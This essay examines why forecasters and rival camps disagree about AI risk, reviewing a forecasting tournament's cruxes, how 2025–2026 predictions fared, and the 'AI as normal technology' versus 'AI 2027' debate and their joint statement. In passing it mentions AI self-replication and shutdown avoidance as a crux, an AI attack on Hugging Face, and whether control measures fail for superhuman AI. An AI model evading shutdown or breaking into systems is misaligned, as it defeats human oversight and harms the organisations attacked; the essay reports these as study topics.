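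Some sceptics also wanted much the same response as their opponents. One thought governments should react to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". On this view, the gap between 0.12% and 20% matters less for policy than it seems to.

The participants also looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. A good crux is an event that has a reasonable chance of happening and whose outcome would change people's minds. In an illustration from Rosenberg and colleagues, a sceptic starts at a 1% chance of catastrophe and gives some event a 20% chance of happening. The sceptic's estimate rises to 3.4% if the event happens and falls to 0.4% if it doesn't.

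One of the strongest cruxes, out of about 250 ideas considered, was whether the evaluator METR or a similar group would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Other cruxes mattered mostly to one side. The concerned group wanted to see how alignment research went, while the sceptics wanted to see whether AI would produce lethal technologies or seek power in harmful ways. The attack on Hugging Face is closer to the real-world demonstrations that sceptics asked for than anything available in 2023, although breaking into a company is easier than surviving attempts at shutdown.

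People in each group also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That can be sensible, since a trusted colleague may have seen new evidence, but it could also stop a whole group from changing its view if everyone waits for someone else to go first.

Koçak and colleagues cite this project as independent evidence that people disagree about causes and forecasts rather than values, because months of discussion should have revealed any hidden differences in values. But participants gave probabilities, so two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% would have counted as agreeing, even if one thought the benefits of AI were worth the risk and the other found it unacceptable.

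### How the forecasts have turned out

Several forecasts about AI made in 2022 or later can now be checked. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve from the tournament from which the sceptics were drawn. On the four about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Taken alone, that result favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by nearly four to one.

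Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change. So expecting slow change is a good habit in general, but it led the superforecasters to poor forecasts on AI.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found the same pattern over the 18 months to October: superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of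 the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030, so this result supports his view, but he also checked his own forecasts. He had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had solved 94% by September.

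Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were more accurate on some benchmarks than on others. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median respondent to one survey expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The same respondents underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 points.

Some of the people giving the loudest warnings expected progress to be faster than it was. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario they co-wrote, and later raised this to about 75%. But in September 2026 Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion, well above the $38 billion the scenario gave its leading company. AI has had no large effect on employment or economic growth, as Todd and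 most other forecasters expected. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption takes much longer than invention.

None of this directly tests anyone's estimate of extinction risk. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between how accurate people were on short-term questions and how much existential risk they expected. A superforecaster who was wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad could still be right that killing every human would be extremely difficult. But a superforecaster whose low estimate of the risk depended on AI improving slowly should have raised it by now.

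## Whether the camps hold rival worldviews

The Forecasting Research Institute paired sceptics of AI risk with people worried about AI, but eight weeks of reading and argument barely changed the sceptics' views. One explanation is that the two groups hold different worldviews. A worldview is a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, methods and values that support one another, so a single fact rarely weakens it much. Another is that people in different camps mostly misunderstand each other, and would disagree less if they used words in the same way.

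Two teams have argued, and sometimes collaborated, since 2025, and their exchange is a good test of whether the camps hold rival worldviews. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread as electricity did. The AI Futures Project, whose writers include Scott Alexander, published the scenario "AI 2027", in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses humans.

### Why new wording might not help

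The case for the worldview explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can mention everything about AI, so people stress what they think matters most.
2. What they think matters depends on their picture of how technology changes the world.
3. The parts of that picture support one another, so people can't easily replace one and keep the rest.
4. New wording leaves the picture as it was, and so leaves the disagreement as it was.

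The two teams interpret the same survey differently. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor stressed the small share of working hours. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Alexander and his colleagues replied that time is a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. They care most about adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. An office worker's hours with a chatbot matter a great deal if AI changes the world by spreading through the economy, but hardly matter if it does so by speeding up the laboratories that build it.

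The philosopher Elisabeth Camp has studied how people who accept the same facts can still understand a subject differently. On her account, a perspective is a disposition to notice some features of a subject and use them to explain others, and a frame is a phrase, metaphor or image that expresses a perspective. She distinguishes prominent features, which catch our attention, from central ones, which explain the rest. The automation of AI research is central for the AI Futures Project, but Narayanan and Kapoor barely mention it. Each team could borrow the other's vocabulary and still explain events by different causes. But Camp thinks people can take up a perspective temporarily without adopting it, as readers do with a novel, so different perspectives needn't stop opponents from understanding each other.

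The argument is weakest at its first step, inferring a worldview from a frame, because people also choose frames they expect to persuade others. A campaigner who fears extinction may talk about jobs because voters care about jobs. Changing that campaigner's wording would indeed leave the worldview unchanged, but nobody could have inferred the worldview from the original wording.

### The duck and the rabbit

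In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, an essay for Vox, Sigal Samuel (2025) concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the work of what Samuel calls the "normalist" camp each offer a whole worldview. Samuel, a journalist trained in philosophy, usually finds it easy to weigh an argument against its counterargument. Here, each side seemed convincing until Samuel turned to the other, much as people can see a duck or a rabbit in the same drawing but never both at once. Samuel recommends taking each worldview apart, because its interlocking parts can hide a faulty assumption or a value the reader doesn't share.

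That is good advice, but the essay's title goes too far. Yudkowsky and Soares do argue that training gives developers little control over a system's goals, and a reader can accept or reject that argument without sharing their hopes for the galaxy. The drawing is also an imperfect comparison, because no fact settles whether it shows a duck, whereas a superintelligence, if somebody builds one, will either kill everyone or not. And people who can't picture both futures at once can still assign them probabilities, such as 30% and 70%.

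### Whether there is a middle ground

Many people have looked for a position halfway between the two camps. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this is harder than it looks, because each view has its own account of cause and effect. Someone who combines parts of both may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge".

People who believe that AI will soon do everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply, can't also expect displaced workers to move into new tasks as they did after earlier inventions, because the AI would be better at those tasks too. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that if their own view is wrong, it is more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly.

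But being unsure which account is right is different from mixing them. A forecaster who gives a blizzard and clear skies an even chance isn't predicting light snow, and can sensibly tell people to keep a shovel handy. Similarly, a government could give each team's view a substantial probability and look for policies that would be tolerable in either case.

People can also accept parts of either worldview without accepting it wholesale. In the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction of the opposing view's claims from their speed and scale. Supporters of that view expect AI to automate AI research, become superintelligent and transform the world. Someone could agree that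 AI will do most of the work of improving AI and still expect hospitals and power grids to take decades to change.

Two worldviews are also too few to cover the debate. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor set their view against both utopian and dystopian visions, which they said tend to treat AI as something like a separate species. That description fits Yudkowsky better than Andreessen, who thinks it is a category error to imagine AI deciding to kill anyone. Watters (2026) rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal" frame in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series of critical perspectives on AI in education.

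### The argument about forecasting elections

Narayanan and Kapoor's best illustration of people talking past each other is a dispute over forecasting. They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams with simple software. They argued that such events are partly random and that good forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict.

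They summarized Alexander's reply as being about human biological limits, and quoted a paragraph from it about evolution on the African savanna. They answered that they had never regarded human ability as fixed by biology, since people keep improving their tools. They said they had read the reply several times and still couldn't work out exactly where the two sides disagreed.

Most of that part of the reply is about how forecasting has improved, and the savanna comes up only at the end. Alexander and his colleagues describe how the psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying forecasters around 1985 and identified a few who beat the previous best, and how the forecasting site Metaculus later found better ways to combine many people's predictions. They argue that somebody looking for the limit of human forecasting in 1980 would have wrongly settled on professional pundits. They also quote the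 condition about teams with simple software and agree that it describes the state of the art. Both sides therefore believe that tools matter, and some of the confusion came from reading one paragraph as the whole argument.

The remaining disagreement is about how much better than today's best teams any forecaster could be. Contests can help answer that if the rules are clear. Narayanan and Kapoor add that advances in AI could improve human forecasters too. This is true, but it makes their prediction harder to test, because a team that can consult the best AI can copy its answer. The comparison tests the prediction only if the team is limited to the simple software in the original prediction.

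The prediction has held so far. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that humans took the top two places in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament and a bot came third. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says professionals also still led individual bots on a Metaculus leaderboard. The post questions studies that claim parity because they use already resolved questions, whose answers can leak into the test.

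Alexander calls the prediction a "great test case" and expects a decisive answer within about two years. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), he gave about 70–30 odds that AI will go far beyond the best humans. But his rough estimates of the gain are modest. If a prediction market gave an event a 50% chance and the event then happened, the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54% and 62%. If the figure turns out to be 56%, Alexander could say he was right, and Narayanan and Kapoor could say that AI hadn't "meaningfully" outperformed anyone. They would do well to agree now on what margin counts as meaningful.

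Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks the result won't matter much. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that there is a low limit on how good anyone can get at forecasting, but he expects AI to become far better than humans at most other things. He compares their prediction to saying that AI won't beat humans at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. His position consistently combines Narayanan and Kapoor's view of forecasting with the other team's view of superintelligence.

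In a post complaining that other people won't trust AI forecasting systems enough, Alexander also admitted, "I still reject them the first time they really challenge my worldview." He had asked two systems how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty slowing AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander's movement has put much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably outside what the systems were good at. He had a reason, since AI experts have beaten superforecasters on questions about AI.

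### Disagreement over what counts as evidence

More careful reading wouldn't remove every dispute between the teams. Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They don't want governments to base policy on probabilities for such risks, because nobody has the record of similar events or the precise model needed to calculate them.

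Alexander and his colleagues reply that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't class as speculative. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. Alexander and his colleagues also cite early March 2020, when some people extrapolated from the spread of the coronavirus in Wuhan, while others thought a global disaster unlikely because most alarming trends fizzle out.

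One pandemic doesn't show that extrapolation is usually right, and Alexander and his colleagues acknowledge false alarms such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. But they are right that not knowing whether a risk is zero is no reason to treat it as zero. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this and still prefer institutions that cope with many kinds of surprise over policies that depend on a numerical estimate. This disagreement about method is good evidence for the worldview explanation, because it affects how each team would interpret almost any new result.

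### What the rivals agreed on

In July 2025, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", attended a two-day workshop held by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, the two teams published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft.

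Much of the agreement came from defining "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both teams agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within ten years. Their dispute over whether AI is "normal" had therefore been partly about definitions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint, that even the AI Narayanan describes would be highly abnormal by ordinary standards.

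The remaining disagreements were large. Daniel Kokotajlo, Larsen and Eli Lifland, who signed for "AI 2027", gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They also doubted that a laboratory could produce strong AGI by itself, because the system would need to learn from the real world at the real world's pace. Everyone agreed that alignment was unsolved, but only Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland thought other ways of controlling AI would fail as it became superhuman.

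The failed workshop is weaker evidence of common ground than it seems. Both worldviews predicted a few fairly ordinary years, so agreement about those years can't show that the views are similar. Two people can also agree that something "probably won't happen" when one gives it a 5% chance and the other 40%.

### How the shared predictions are doing

| What both teams expected | Position in early December 2026 |
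|---|---|
| AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | Too early to tell |
| People will still do most jobs in early 2029 | Holding so far |
| Automating parts of AI research will speed it up, but not dramatically | In doubt |
| AI will not be able to discover new science independently in early 2029 | Already wrong for mathematics |

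In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, more than two and a half years before the date in the joint statement. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that in November, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The Erdős result is the clearer counterexample to the prediction because the Riemann proof had a human co-author.

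Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that mathematics isn't the kind of science they meant. They expect the need for experiments, especially on people and organizations, to delay AI, and a proof doesn't need experiments. That distinction fits their theory, but they didn't make it in the joint statement. Their prediction could still hold for drug trials and economics.

Both teams made the failed prediction, but they may not deserve equal blame. If Narayanan and Kapoor had given independent discovery by 2029 a 5% chance and the "AI 2027" team had given it 40%, the result would favour the "AI 2027" view by eight to one, even though both teams had called the discovery unlikely. They published no such figures, so nobody can work out the real ratio. A joint statement with probabilities would have been more useful.

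On AI research, Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a November report on Anthropic by the evaluator METR. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration, with "substantial uncertainty", to AI's help with writing code. If that is right, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. The joint statement doesn't define "dramatically", so each team could say it had been right. Salvaggio also notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

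### What the two teams have changed

"AI 2027" predicts an upheaval on the grounds that AI will take over AI research. Its writers moved their median dates back by two to four years between April and November 2025 but kept the same reason for expecting an upheaval.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a breakthrough shouldn't weaken their thesis, any more than a disappointing model should strengthen it. That is reasonable as long as other evidence could count against the thesis. They plan to look for such evidence by tracking when AI agents cross thresholds that would make their claims harder to defend.

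In a footnote to their 2025 guide, they conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself. Narayanan (2026) gave this exception more prominence in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but wasn't "losing sleep" over it, because he thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also invited listeners to place themselves on a "spectrum" between expecting AI to replace people and expecting it to amplify them, which leaves more room for a middle position than the guide did.

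Both teams have changed their dates and emphasis but kept their accounts of cause and effect. Stubborn people would do this, but so would reasonable people whose main predictions are for dates that haven't arrived yet.

### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on reasons

The joint statement's signatories also want independent auditors to test the most advanced systems during and after training, whistleblowers to have stronger protection, and governments to have enough expertise to follow the industry. They oppose giving today's AI control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and they want governments to watch for any company secretly using AI to make rapid advances in AI.

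The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it an incompletely theorized agreement when people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommended such agreements to researchers divided over whether to prioritize AI's near-term or long-term dangers. It argues that they suit cases where the underlying dispute won't end soon and the practical problem can't wait, and it cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a success. One of its examples for AI is rules against AI-generated disinformation. One supporter may want such rules to protect the next election, while another may want them so that society can still think clearly when much more powerful AI arrives.

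People can even support the same policies for opposite reasons. In *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic of Narayanan and Kapoor thinks their policy conclusions may be correct precisely because AI isn't normal. The critic argues that the technology's danger makes it more important not to slow down defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

Stix and Maas warn that these agreements can break suddenly, because nobody has worked out when they stop applying. The joint statement could clearly break this way if auditors found a system close to strong AGI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues might want the company to stop training it, while Narayanan and Kapoor might want to restrict what it could access. Stix and Maas also fear that a quick agreement on one policy could end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better one. And they warn against principles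 so vague that they commit nobody to anything. Protection for whistleblowers is specific enough to avoid this problem, but the statement's rule that AI must not make "important decisions" is too vague unless someone specifies which decisions are important.

An agreement between two camps can also leave out the others. The signatories all think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, a view Emily Bender and Alex Hanna could hardly endorse. The agreement also covers only part of what Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026. His proposal to put outside evaluators inside AI companies is close to what both teams had requested ten months earlier, but they had not asked for the slower pace of development he also proposed.
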